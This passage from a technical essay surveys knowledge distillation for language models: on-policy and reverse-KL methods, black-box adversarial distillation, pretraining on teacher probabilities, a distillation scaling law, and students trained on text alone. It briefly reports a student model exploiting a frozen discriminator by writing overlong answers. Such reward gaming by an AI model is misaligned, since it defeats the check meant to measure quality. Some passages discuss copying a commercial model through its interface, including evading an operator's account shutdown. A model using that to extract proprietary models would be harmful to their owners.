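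In the earlier comparisons on fixed text, adding the teacher's probabilities usually changed scores by less than 3 points. The 7.5- and 9.6-point leads above are much larger, so using the student's own text probably matters a lot. But the models and tests differ, and the effects of the student's text and the teacher's probabilities can't simply be added together, because the student's text is of little use until something evaluates it.

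Plain fine-tuning on a model's own text can harm the model. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own answers, sampled at temperature 1. The average gradient should have been zero, but the model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The lab attributes this to finite batches, which each differ a little from the model's true distribution and so produce updates that move the model away from where it started.

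Teacher scores don't have this problem. If the student matches the teacher exactly, every token scores zero and the student doesn't change. The noise also shrinks as the student improves. With the half-trained student in the "mat" example, the variance of a one-token reverse KL gradient is about 0.23, and it falls to 0.07 once the student has closed half the gap at every token. The gradient from a token sampled from the teacher has a variance of 0.52 at both points. Scoring each token with a single number therefore removes much of the noise that makes sampled text inefficient late in training.

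Having the teacher score more candidate tokens at each position seems to add little. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring only the token the student wrote with scoring the student's 1, 4, 16 or 64 most likely tokens. Scoring the written token worked about as well as scoring the top 4, 16 or 64, and going beyond 4 brought negligible gains. Scoring just the single most likely token was clearly worse. The comparison used one pair of models and did not include the full vocabulary, but it suggests that an interface returning one log-probability per supplied token provides most of what on-policy distillation needs.

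The student's text may not need to be fresh either. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) compared the usual method, which continually generates new student answers, with training on a fixed set of them. The new answers were often unnecessary, and sometimes harmful when the teacher and student were poorly aligned. Someone with brief access to the teacher's scores could therefore collect them for one large batch of student text and train on it later.

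#### What reverse KL is slow to teach

A student can't get a score for a token it never writes. Even with the teacher's full distribution, reverse KL is slow to raise unlikely tokens, because its gradient for each token's logit, unlike forward KL's Q(v) − P(v), includes the student's own probability as a factor:

Q(v) × [log(Q(v)/P(v)) − KL(Q‖P)]

Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the student gives it 0.0001, and both divide the remaining probability among the other tokens in the same proportions. The gradient of the forward KL with respect to the student's logits is then about 360 times larger than that of the reverse KL.

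Strauss and colleagues tested this with 96 Python functions released after the student model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base. When they trained the student on its own text, forward KL and an equal mix of forward and reverse KL both quickly taught it to use the new functions, but reverse KL alone was less effective. On competition mathematics, where the student could already solve some problems, reverse KL did as well or better, and its advantage grew with teacher size. They suggest that forward KL pushes a small student toward reasoning it can't carry out reliably.

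Which loss works better also depends on where the text comes from and how good the teacher is. Strauss and colleagues cite *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) as evidence that forward KL is more stable when the source of the text changes. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that a misleading teacher can suppress correct answers under reverse KL, while forward KL preserves an expert's contribution.

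This helps explain why the Qwen Team and Thinking Machines Lab trained on teacher-written text first. That text can introduce words and methods the student would never have generated, and scoring then helps the student choose among them.

### When a better teacher does not help

On-policy distillation can fail completely even when the teacher scores well on tests. Li and colleagues trained a 1.5B reasoning model with two teachers of similar mathematical ability. The student closed more than 80 percent of the gap to the first teacher, which was the same 1.5B model after further reinforcement learning. It didn't improve at all with the second, a slightly stronger 7B model from its own family.

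Li and colleagues then reversed the successful experiment, using the improved 1.5B model as the student. When its own earlier version was the teacher, the student fell back to its old level, as expected. It fell to the same level when the teacher was the 7B model, even though that model scored higher than the student. They conclude that the student copies the teacher's way of reasoning rather than its test score, and that a larger model trained on the same data may have little new to teach.

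Training works better if the teacher and student already favour similar tokens. The share of likely tokens common to both models rose steadily in the successful run but hardly moved in the failed one. Yet the failed teacher's scores still separated correct answers from wrong ones as well as the successful teacher's did, so they contained information that the student failed to learn from. Li and colleagues suspect that the failed teacher's signals at different tokens partly cancelled out, but they haven't tested this.

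Text from the teacher can help in some of these cases. With a Qwen3 4B teacher and a 1.7B base model, fine-tuning on 200,000 teacher answers before on-policy distillation gave much better results than on-policy distillation alone, and the improvement lasted throughout training. But the combined method used far more data, so the comparison doesn't show that this was the best use of the extra data.

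Teacher scoring also works less well on long answers. Li and colleagues got their best results with answers of up to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens, and training became unstable at 10,000 and 15,000. They also had the teacher finish partial student answers. This raised accuracy by 37 percentage points when the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, but by only 2 points after 16,000. By that point the student's text was very unlike the teacher's own, so the teacher's scores were probably less useful too.

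### A substitute that needs only text

Someone without scoring access can train another model to do the judging. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, call their version Generative Adversarial Distillation, or GAD. The judge, called a discriminator, starts as a copy of the student with an added output that gives each complete answer a score D. It learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's by minimising

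−log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and reinforcement learning favours those with higher scores. As the student gets harder to tell apart from the teacher, the discriminator keeps learning too. When Ye and colleagues froze it instead, the student found a way to exploit it after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens.

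The discriminator works even when the teacher and student use different tokenizers. But it gives one score per answer, so unlike a teacher's log-probabilities, its output doesn't show at which token the answer went wrong. It also has to learn the teacher's preferences from examples.

Ye and colleagues collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 chat prompts and trained several open models on them. GPT-4o graded the results on held-out prompts from the same collection (LMSYS) and on three other sets. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student, the scores were:

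| Model | LMSYS | Dolly | SelfInst | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 50.0 | 49.1 | 49.4 | 50.0 |
| Sequence-level distillation | 50.6 | 48.2 | 49.4 | 49.7 |
| GAD | 52.1 | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 51.7 | 49.8 | 49.7 | 49.9 |

GAD beat sequence-level distillation on all four sets, and human graders generally preferred its answers. The 14B student trained with GAD also scored above its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, but this doesn't mean it had become as capable. On Vicuna, the student matched GPT-5-Chat before any distillation, so scores on that set barely separate the two models.

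The scale is part of the reason. GPT-4o writes a reference answer to each prompt, then rates both answers from 1 to 10. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, who use the same grading prompt, calculate the score as

100 × student's rating / (student's rating + reference's rating)

If the reference gets an 8, a score of 50.0 means a rating of 8.0 and a score of 51.7 means about 8.6. The untrained student and GPT-5-Chat then differ by about half a point out of ten.

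The grading may also favour GAD. GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail, and GAD's answers averaged 439 tokens on LMSYS, compared with 329 for GPT-5-Chat. Ye and colleagues also relied partly on GPT-4o scores to choose which saved version of each student to report. Most chat prompts also don't require the difficult reasoning that separates a frontier model from a good small one.

### Better discriminators and harder tests

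The September 2026 follow-up by Cui and colleagues improves the method and tests it more thoroughly. They noticed that GAD's discriminator learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, while the student learns from score differences among its own eight answers. The discriminator sometimes gives those eight nearly equal scores, which leaves the student little to learn from. Their method, GRGC, trains the discriminator to spread the scores out and then enlarges the bigger differences.

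They also graded the same students with two different models. For a 3B Qwen2.5 student learning from GPT-5-Chat, the LMSYS scores were:

| Model | Graded by Qwen2.5-72B | Graded by GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 45.8 | 54.8 |
| Sequence-level distillation | 47.1 | 55.7 |
| GAD | 48.4 | 56.4 |
| GRGC | 50.2 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 51.2 | 66.1 |

With Qwen2.5-72B as the grader, GRGC closed 81 percent of the gap to the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, and GAD closed 49 percent. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the figures were 51 and 15 percent. GRGC did better under both graders, but how close the students came to the teacher depended on the grader.

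Tests with fixed correct answers avoid the problem of choosing a grader. Cui and colleagues tested 1.5B students on three mathematics benchmarks. The students tested on MATH500 had trained on GPT-5-Chat's answers to chat prompts, only 3.4 percent of which involved mathematics. The students tested on the other two had trained on 30,000 problems with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1.

| Test | Before | Sequence-level | GAD | GRGC |
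|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 46.4 | 39.8 | 44.0 | 49.6 |
| Minerva Math | 11.4 | 14.0 | 15.1 | 17.7 |
| Gaokao-MathQA | 43.5 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 49.1 |

After chat training, the GAD student was worse at mathematics than before, although the same kind of training had raised its chat scores. GRGC improved on the original student in all three tests and beat sequence-level distillation by 3.7 to 9.8 points. Yang and colleagues found margins in the same range for on-policy distillation with log-probabilities, but with different teachers, students and tests. Neither GAD paper compares its students with one trained on the teacher's scores, so it is unclear how much of the benefit of access to those scores a discriminator can provide.

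Using a discriminator instead of the teacher's scores has one practical advantage for someone copying a model. The discriminator can reuse stored teacher answers throughout training, while scoring new student text requires continued access to the teacher. Once the copier has collected the answers, the operator can no longer stop the training by closing the account.

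## Small open models trained on teacher probabilities

On-policy distillation improves a model that can already write. A developer that owns the teacher can also use its probabilities much earlier, during pretraining, when the student learns from trillions of tokens of web pages, code and articles. In most published tests, matching the teacher's distribution on this text produces a better student than ordinary pretraining on the same number of tokens. However, the baseline in these tests is mostly human-written text, so they don't measure how much the probabilities add beyond text sampled from the teacher.

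### Gemma

The most direct test by a developer comes from Google's Gemma models. *Gemma 2* (2024), by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, describes three open-weight models. The team trained the largest, with 27 billion parameters, in the ordinary way on 13 trillion tokens. It trained the 9B model on 8 trillion tokens and the 2B model on 2 trillion using a larger teacher's probabilities, and describes the 9B model's distillation as "from 27B to 9B". More text was improving small models only slowly, so the team wanted them to get more information from each token.

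To test this choice, the team trained a 2B model on 500 billion tokens with and without a 7B teacher. The distilled model averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks and the other 60.3. The team also measured how well smaller students predicted new text:

| Student | Perplexity without a teacher | Perplexity with a 7B teacher | Difference in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200M | 23 | 21 | 0.09 |
| 400M | 19 | 17 | 0.11 |
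| 1B | 17 | 15 | 0.13 |

The distilled 400M student predicted text about as well as the 1B student without a teacher.

These students trained on the same amount of text, but distillation used more computation. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, and running a finished model takes two. The 2B student therefore needs about 12 billion operations per token, and its 7B teacher adds another 14 billion. With the same total computation, the student without a teacher could have trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens instead of 500 billion.

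The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using distillation to train all four sizes of Gemma 3. The 1B model trained on 2 trillion tokens, the 4B on 4 trillion, the 12B on 12 trillion and the 27B on 14 trillion. At each position, the team sampled 256 tokens from the teacher's distribution, about 0.1 percent of the vocabulary, then set the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescaled the remaining ones to sum to one. The report's pretraining section doesn't give the teacher's size, and its ablation compares a small teacher with a large one but doesn't include a model trained without a teacher.

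The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers models of 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, describes pretraining only as similar to Gemma 3's. Google apparently still trains on teacher probabilities, but this description adds no evidence that doing so helps.

### Pruned models and other recent releases

Meta and NVIDIA combined distillation with pruning, which makes a small model by removing parts of a large one. Pruning lowers the model's performance, and further training restores it. Meta pruned Llama 3.1 8B to make the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2, and pretrained them on up to 9 trillion tokens, using the logits of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as targets. Meta's model card doesn't compare the results with models trained without a teacher.

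NVIDIA's Minitron project pruned a 15B model to 8B and 4B, then retrained each on about 94 billion tokens with the original as teacher. NVIDIA reported that this took up to 40 times fewer tokens than training such models from scratch. But the reduction comes from pruning and distillation together, because a pruned student keeps much of the original model's knowledge in its weights. *Let the Data Decide* (Yuan, Li and Xu, 2026) cites the project's finding that distillation was critical for recovery after pruning, and also cites it as evidence that soft targets alone can work better than a mixture with the ordinary next-token loss.

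Yuan and colleagues list several newer families that use distillation, including Ministral 3 and SlimQwen, which also compress larger models. The LFM2 family keeps only the teacher's top k tokens but trains the student on their total probability as well as the proportions among them. Training on the total should prevent the drift in tail mass that Khanbayov and Kurban found.

Some developers avoid truncation by sending the teacher's hidden state to the machines that train the student, which rebuild the full distribution from it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this method and notes that DeepSeek-V4 uses it too. Khanbayov and Kurban report that the hidden state of Qwen3 8B takes 8,192 bytes per position, compared with 303,872 for all the logits. Rebuilding the distribution requires the teacher's output layer, so the method suits developers who own the teacher or use one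 with open weights.

Some developers with access to a teacher's probabilities don't rely on them. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) observe that recent industrial models mainly use text written by a teacher, citing reports on Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. Qwen3's small models were distilled first from teacher-written text and then from the teacher's logits.

### A scaling law for distillation

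Busbridge and colleagues worked out a formula that predicts how good a distilled student will be. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. In ordinary pretraining, a model's loss falls with its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here E is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset get, and the other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. For a distilled student, the loss on real text follows

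L_S = L_T + G × (A′/N_S^α′ + B′/D_S^β′)^γ′

G = L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁)

where L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S the student's size and D_S the number of tokens it trains on. L̃_S is the loss the same student would reach on that many tokens without a teacher. The formula fits the experiments to within about 1 percent.

The term in brackets after G shrinks as the student grows or trains longer. G increases as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to match. Improving the teacher therefore lowers the first term of L_S and raises the second. A better teacher helps as long as the first effect is larger, but beyond some point it makes the student worse. The constant d₁ marks the ratio of L_T to L̃_S at which the dependence on the teacher changes. The formula is only approximate for weak teachers, because it never gives a student a lower loss than its teacher,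 although some real students did beat theirs.

#### When distillation beats ordinary pretraining

Busbridge and colleagues used the formula to compare distillation with ordinary pretraining at equal cost. The answer depends on what the budget includes:

Total cost = student's training + teacher's predictions + teacher's own training

If the teacher's computation isn't counted, distillation does better than ordinary pretraining at modest budgets, but pretraining catches up once there is enough text or computation. Larger students need more of either to reach that point. The same pattern holds when the budget includes the computation used to make the teacher's predictions.

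If the budget must also cover training the teacher, and the developer wants only one student, ordinary pretraining always gives a lower loss than distillation. Distillation is worthwhile only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, such as serving customers or training a family of models. Google and Meta both had such teachers.

Ordinary pretraining catches up with distillation because a model trained on unlimited text can reach the lowest loss its size allows. The teacher's errors also affect a distilled student, and more text doesn't remove them.

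### How much text a teacher saves

Peng, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models*, measured students at several points during training, so their results show how much training text distillation can save. They pretrained students of five sizes on 100 billion tokens, using the 9B and 32B versions of GLM-4 as teachers. Storing every logit would have taken 58.6 petabytes, so at each position they kept only the most probable tokens that together held 95 percent of the probability, up to 100 tokens. This reduced storage to about 15 terabytes. They then fine-tuned every student on the same kind of instruction data and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks.

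| Student | No teacher | 9B teacher | 32B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 330M | 32.6 | 32.1 | 31.6 |
| 670M | 33.6 | 33.8 | 34.2 |
| 1.9B | 37.7 | 38.3 | 37.9 |
| 3.8B | 42.0 | 44.9 | 42.9 |
| 6.8B | 44.9 | 48.0 | 47.4 |

The smallest students gained little or nothing, while the two largest gained about 3 points from the 9B teacher. Differences of less than a point mean little, because changing how many teacher probabilities the 1.9B student was trained on moved its average between 38.1 and 39.6 with no clear trend.

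With 500 billion training tokens, distillation from the 9B teacher raised the 1.9B student's final score from 44.2 to 45.4 and the 3.8B student's from 50.2 to 53.7. The distilled 3.8B student reached 50.9 after about 250 billion tokens, so it needed roughly half as much text to match the 3.8B student trained without a teacher. The 1.9B student needed about two-thirds as much text to match its counterpart.

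By the same rule of thumb, running the 9B teacher nearly doubles the computation per token for the 3.8B student, so matching the score from ordinary pretraining with half the tokens saves only about 10 percent of total computation. For the 1.9B student, distillation uses about 70 percent more computation than ordinary pretraining to reach the same score. Storing the teacher's probabilities and reusing them for several students divides the teacher's computation among them.

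Peng and colleagues' 1.9B student gained 1.2 points, much less than the 7.4 points in the Gemma 2 test, although the model sizes and token counts are similar. The benchmarks differ, and instruction tuning may have narrowed the gap between Peng and colleagues' students. Truncating and rescaling the targets may also have reduced the gain.

Better settings also helped. Peng and colleagues' best recipe raised the 1.9B student to 41.2 after 100 billion tokens. It mixed in some of the ordinary loss and kept the learning rate at its maximum for most of training. The learning-rate schedule alone raised the student trained without a teacher from 37.7 to 38.2, so not all of the improvement came from distillation.

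### When a stronger teacher hurts

In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the 32B teacher produced worse students than the 9B teacher at four of the five sizes. They suggest that distillation works when the student has at least about a tenth of the teacher's parameters. But Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher can also become too capable for its student by training on more text.

The Gemma Team found that a smaller teacher was better when the student trained briefly, and a larger one was better when it trained for longer. One explanation, based on the scaling law, is that more training makes it easier for the student to match either teacher, so the larger teacher's lower loss eventually matters more than the difficulty of imitating it.

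Lu and Liu tested 24 teachers on a 1.7B student trained on 50 billion tokens of educational web pages. The teachers had 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and had trained on 10 to 300 billion tokens. An 8B teacher trained on 100 billion tokens improved the student's perplexity on other kinds of text by 8.9 percent compared with no teacher. A stronger 8B teacher, trained on 300 billion tokens, improved it by 7.2 percent.

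In the scaling law of Busbridge and colleagues, a teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. Lu and Liu found the same on text like the training data when the soft targets had a high weight. On other kinds of text, a smaller teacher could produce a better student than a larger one with a lower loss, so choosing a teacher by its loss alone could lead to a worse student.

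### Better knowledge or a denser signal

The gain from pretraining with a teacher could come from the teacher's knowledge or from training on a whole distribution at each position. To separate these effects, a developer would have to pretrain another student on text sampled from the teacher. None of the comparisons described here includes such a student.

One of Peng and colleagues' experiments comes close to comparing soft targets with text sampled from the teacher. They kept only the teacher's most likely token at each position and trained the 1.9B student to predict that instead of the token in the human text. This student averaged 38.4, compared with 38.3 for the student that saw up to 100 probabilities and 37.7 for the student without a teacher. The teacher's top token alone therefore gave the whole benefit, which was small. Peng and colleagues suggest that the teacher filters out noise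 in the corpus. They report that Apple used this single-token method to pretrain its own models.

The experiment only partly tests training on teacher-written text, because people wrote the context at every position and the student saw the teacher's most likely token instead of a sampled one. The scores are also too close to rank the methods. Still, the experiment gives no sign that the additional probabilities helped.

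Lu and Liu give better evidence that the denser signal helps. They trained a 1.7B student with a teacher of the same size that had seen the same number of training tokens, so the teacher was no more capable. The student's perplexity on other kinds of text still improved by 3.5 percent, about two-fifths of the gain from the best teacher. An 8B student improved by 7.1 percent with an equally trained 8B teacher.

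This doesn't fully isolate the effect of training on probabilities, because the teacher was trained on a different sample of the corpus and could pass on what it learned there. Lu and Liu also tried six weightings of the soft-target loss and reported the best one for each measure. The effect on benchmarks is less certain, because the equal teacher raised the 1.7B student's accuracy by 1.5 percent, while two 3.8B models trained without a teacher differed by about 1.7 percent when only the random seed changed.

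Training on a teacher's probabilities can make a student worse if the teacher is poor. Peng and colleagues trained a 9B teacher from scratch on 400 billion tokens and saved its probabilities during training. A 1.9B student averaged 29.8 when trained on the probabilities from the first 100 billion tokens and 36.3 when trained on those from the last 100 billion. Both scores were lower than the 37.7 averaged by the student trained on human text alone.

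The benefit also depends on the subject. Yuan and colleagues continued pretraining the same model on the same data with either the ordinary loss or soft targets from the teacher's top k tokens. The ordinary loss was better for mathematics and difficult reasoning, while soft targets were better for common sense, factual retrieval and reading comprehension. Using the ordinary loss on mathematics and code and soft targets on everything else gave better overall results than either method alone. On mathematics and code, the teacher was more confident and gave more probability to the actual next token, so soft targets could add less. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in its title, so the pattern may not be general.

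### The cost through a paid interface

Anyone who doesn't own the teacher or its weights has to pay for every token. Suppose an interface charges $1 per million tokens to read text and $10 per million to write it. These are assumed prices, and real ones vary widely between models. Running a pretraining corpus through the teacher would then cost:

| Amount of text | Teacher scores existing text | Teacher writes the text |
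|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens (Peng and colleagues' main runs) | $100,000 | $1 million |
| 500 billion tokens (the Gemma 2 test) | $500,000 | $5 million |
| 2 trillion tokens (Gemma 2 2B) | $2 million | $20 million |
| 14 trillion tokens (Gemma 3 27B) | $14 million | $140 million |

The first price column also assumes scoring access. Without it, the copier would have to pay the second.

Training a 2B student on 2 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²² operations, which would cost about $33,000 on rented processors that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and cost $2 an hour. The interface would therefore cost 60 to 600 times as much as the training. Running an open-weight 7B teacher over the same text on the same processors would cost about $39,000, and a 70B teacher about $390,000.

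Fine-tuning needs much less text than pretraining. *Thoughts on knowledge distillation*, a post on the forum of the AI developer Nous Research, considers a dataset with 120 million tokens of prompts and 270 million tokens of answers. At the assumed prices, generating it with the teacher would cost about $2,800. The post estimates that full logits for the answers would take up 63 tebibytes, while all the text would take up about 1.5 gibibytes. It recommends distillation with probabilities mainly for open-weight teachers. Someone copying a commercial model can start from a pretrained open-weight model and pay only for the fine-tuning data the teacher generates.

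## What students have learned from text alone

In 2023, developers who fine-tuned open-weight models on a commercial model's text got chatbots that sounded like ChatGPT but had much less factual knowledge. From 2025, training on a teacher's text also produced small models that came close to their teachers in competition mathematics. Neither group of students was trained on the teacher's probabilities, so the improvement had other causes.

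### The clones of 2023

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford built *Alpaca*, the first well-known clone of an OpenAI model, for less than $600. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on 52,000 instructions with answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Five of the researchers then compared the two models' answers blind. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. OpenAI's interface could also return log-probabilities for text-davinci-003, but the team trained on the text alone.

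Vicuna followed within weeks. Its developers fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on ShareGPT, so the data was free, and the training cost about $300. GPT-4 graded the answers to 80 questions, and the developers claimed Vicuna reached 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality.

Both evaluations measured which answers looked better to a reader. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether such students had also become more capable. They collected ChatGPT's output from public sources: about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord. They fine-tuned GPT-2 1.5B, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B on up to 150 million tokens of this text.

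About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70 percent of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests with fixed correct answers, covering general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the students did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse.

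The students had learned ChatGPT's style. The last column of this table compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a rough upper limit.

| Similarity to a ChatGPT answer | LLaMA | 20M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
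| Overlap in words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |

One example shows how this could mislead a reader. Given a question about how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method, the best student produced a short overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did. But its answer described REINFORCE as using a separate critic for each action, when REINFORCE has no critic.

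The students' output also became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's text, because they learned to decline the kinds of requests ChatGPT declines.

### Why the clones fell short

Missing probabilities are a poor explanation. If noise in the sampled tokens had held the students back, more text should have helped, but raising the amount to 150 million tokens left the test scores flat or lower. Gudibande and colleagues also trained students on 6,000 short factual questions and answers, which they had ChatGPT write in the style of a test called Natural Questions. This was text alone too, and it worked much better:

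| Training text | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the targeted text closed nearly two-thirds of the gap for the 13B student. ChatGPT's probabilities weren't available through its interface, so nobody could train a matching student on them. They might have helped a little, though soft targets usually changed scores by less than 3 points in the experiments on fixed text.

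Gaps in the training data explain more. Only 16 percent of the prompts in the broad mix were general questions, and another 16 percent involved programming. ChatGPT's answers didn't cover subjects nobody asked about, and the probabilities behind those answers would have added little about them either.

In the targeted experiment, the students may mainly have learned to give short answers in the expected form, using facts that LLaMA already had, because 6,000 questions can't contain many of the facts in the test. Answers on Natural Questions must match the reference exactly to count as correct, so a student trained to write long, friendly paragraphs can be marked wrong even when its answer contains the right fact. Some of the drop from 17 to 10 could be due to this difference in style. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect a conflict between conversational training text and the tests.

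Later experiments support this. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that students often scored lower after training on other models' answers to the Alpaca prompts. Training each student a little more to restore its original style of reasoning, on data unrelated to the tests, recovered most of the loss. The post's tentative explanation is that the students had to reason in a style they weren't good at.

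The learning rate may also have hurt the results. Gudibande and colleagues report a rate of 0.002, which is 25 times the peak rate used to train a successful text-only student in 2025 (described below). A rate that high can overwrite what a model learned in pretraining, though the figure may be a misprint.

Their explanation is that the base models were too weak. Moving to a larger LLaMA model steadily improved the test scores, while adding more of ChatGPT's text did not. In their view, a model gets its knowledge from pretraining, and light fine-tuning mostly teaches it how to use that knowledge. The imitation data was about a thousandth the size of a pretraining corpus, so it couldn't supply the knowledge LLaMA lacked. They expected that matching ChatGPT on a broad range of tasks would take either an enormous and more varied dataset or a better base model.

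I find this mostly convincing, because the students that later succeeded had both.

### DeepSeek-R1's students

In January 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. DeepSeek also released six smaller models that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples of teacher-written text.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how the team made this text. About 600,000 examples came from a partly trained version of R1, which attempted each problem several times. The team kept only the attempts with correct answers, checking them either with a fixed rule or by having DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, compare them with a reference, depending on the problem. They also removed traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. The other 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and came largely from the data used for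 DeepSeek-V3.

The examples averaged 5,355 tokens and totaled about 4.3 billion tokens, 29 times as much text as the largest dataset Gudibande and colleagues used. At the $10 per million tokens assumed earlier, an outsider would pay about $43,000 for this text, plus the cost of the attempts that failed the checks.

The students were Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained them to predict the tokens in the text, without logits or any reinforcement learning afterwards. DeepSeek owned the teacher and could have used the teacher's probabilities, but the Qwen and Llama models divide text into different tokens, which makes those probabilities harder to use. Training on text alone therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek considered the probabilities worthless.

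The team also trained Qwen2.5 32B with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, without a teacher. LiveCodeBench, in the last column, consists of programming contest problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, teacher's text | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, teacher's text | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 32B, teacher's text | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
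| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The 32B student scored about 7 points below DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2024 and nearly 26 points above the same base model trained with reinforcement learning. As in the on-policy experiments, learning from a teacher meant the student had to do little of the search for good methods itself.

Neither 32B model was trained on soft targets, so this comparison doesn't directly measure their effect. But on AIME 2024, training a 32B student on probabilities as well as text could have added at most 7 points before it overtook its teacher.

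The smaller students kept much less of the teacher's ability. All of them learned from the same text, so the large differences between the 1.5B, 7B and 32B students come from their base models, as Gudibande and colleagues would have predicted.

### From a thousand traces to five million

A much smaller set of traces can make a large difference. *s1* (2025) collected 59,000 problems with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models, then selected 1,000 for their quality, difficulty and variety. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on those 1,000 raised its score on AIME 2024 from 26.7 to 50.0. Training on 1,000 traces chosen at random gave only 36.7, and training on all 59,000 gave 53.3, one more problem out of 30 than the selected 1,000.

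A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics, so the student must already have known most of what it needed. The traces probably taught it to work through a problem at length and check its results. In 2023, either LLaMA lacked this kind of unused ability or nobody found it. The DeepSeek student of the same size trained on 800 times as many examples and scored 72.6. The teachers were different, but the gap in scores suggests that more text still helps after the first thousand traces.

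*s1* also controlled how long its model reasoned, either by cutting the reasoning off at a limit or by adding the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop. The score rose to 56.7 with more reasoning. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) found that accuracy rises with length largely because cutting the reasoning short makes the answers worse. Models trained with reinforcement learning can exceed their previous best by reasoning for longer. Students like this one may therefore learn to produce long reasoning without learning to benefit from extra length as much as their teachers do.

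The OpenThoughts project looked for the best way to build large collections of traces. Its third dataset has 1.2 million examples, with QwQ-32B as the teacher. A student based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 53 percent on AIME 2025, about 15 points more than DeepSeek's 7B student, although both learned from text alone. The OpenThoughts data also produced better students than the other public collections tested, including a later version of the *s1* data, across a range of dataset sizes.

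By mid-2025 text-only students were as good as a student that had trained on logits. Su, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Klear-Reasoner*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 1.5 million mathematics and programming examples written by DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated R1. They compared the result with other small models:

| Model | How it learned from a teacher | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench V5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
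| Qwen3-8B | Text, then logits | 76.0 | 67.3 | 57.5 |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B, before reinforcement learning | 1.5 million examples | 75.6 | 70.1 | 58.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Distill-8B | Text from DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 86.0 | 76.3 | 61.0 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 5 million examples | 84.7 | 78.2 | 65.6 |

The first three models in the table all started from Qwen3-8B-Base. The Klear student roughly matched Qwen3-8B, whose developers had used the teacher's logits, and the DeepSeek student beat Qwen3-8B on all three tests. A student with a good teacher and a lot of text can therefore reach this level without the teacher's probabilities. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of soft targets, because the teachers and the training text also differed. The Klear student trained only on mathematics and programming, while Qwen3-8B is a general assistant. The last two models in the table could also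 write longer answers than the first two, whose limit was 32,000 tokens.

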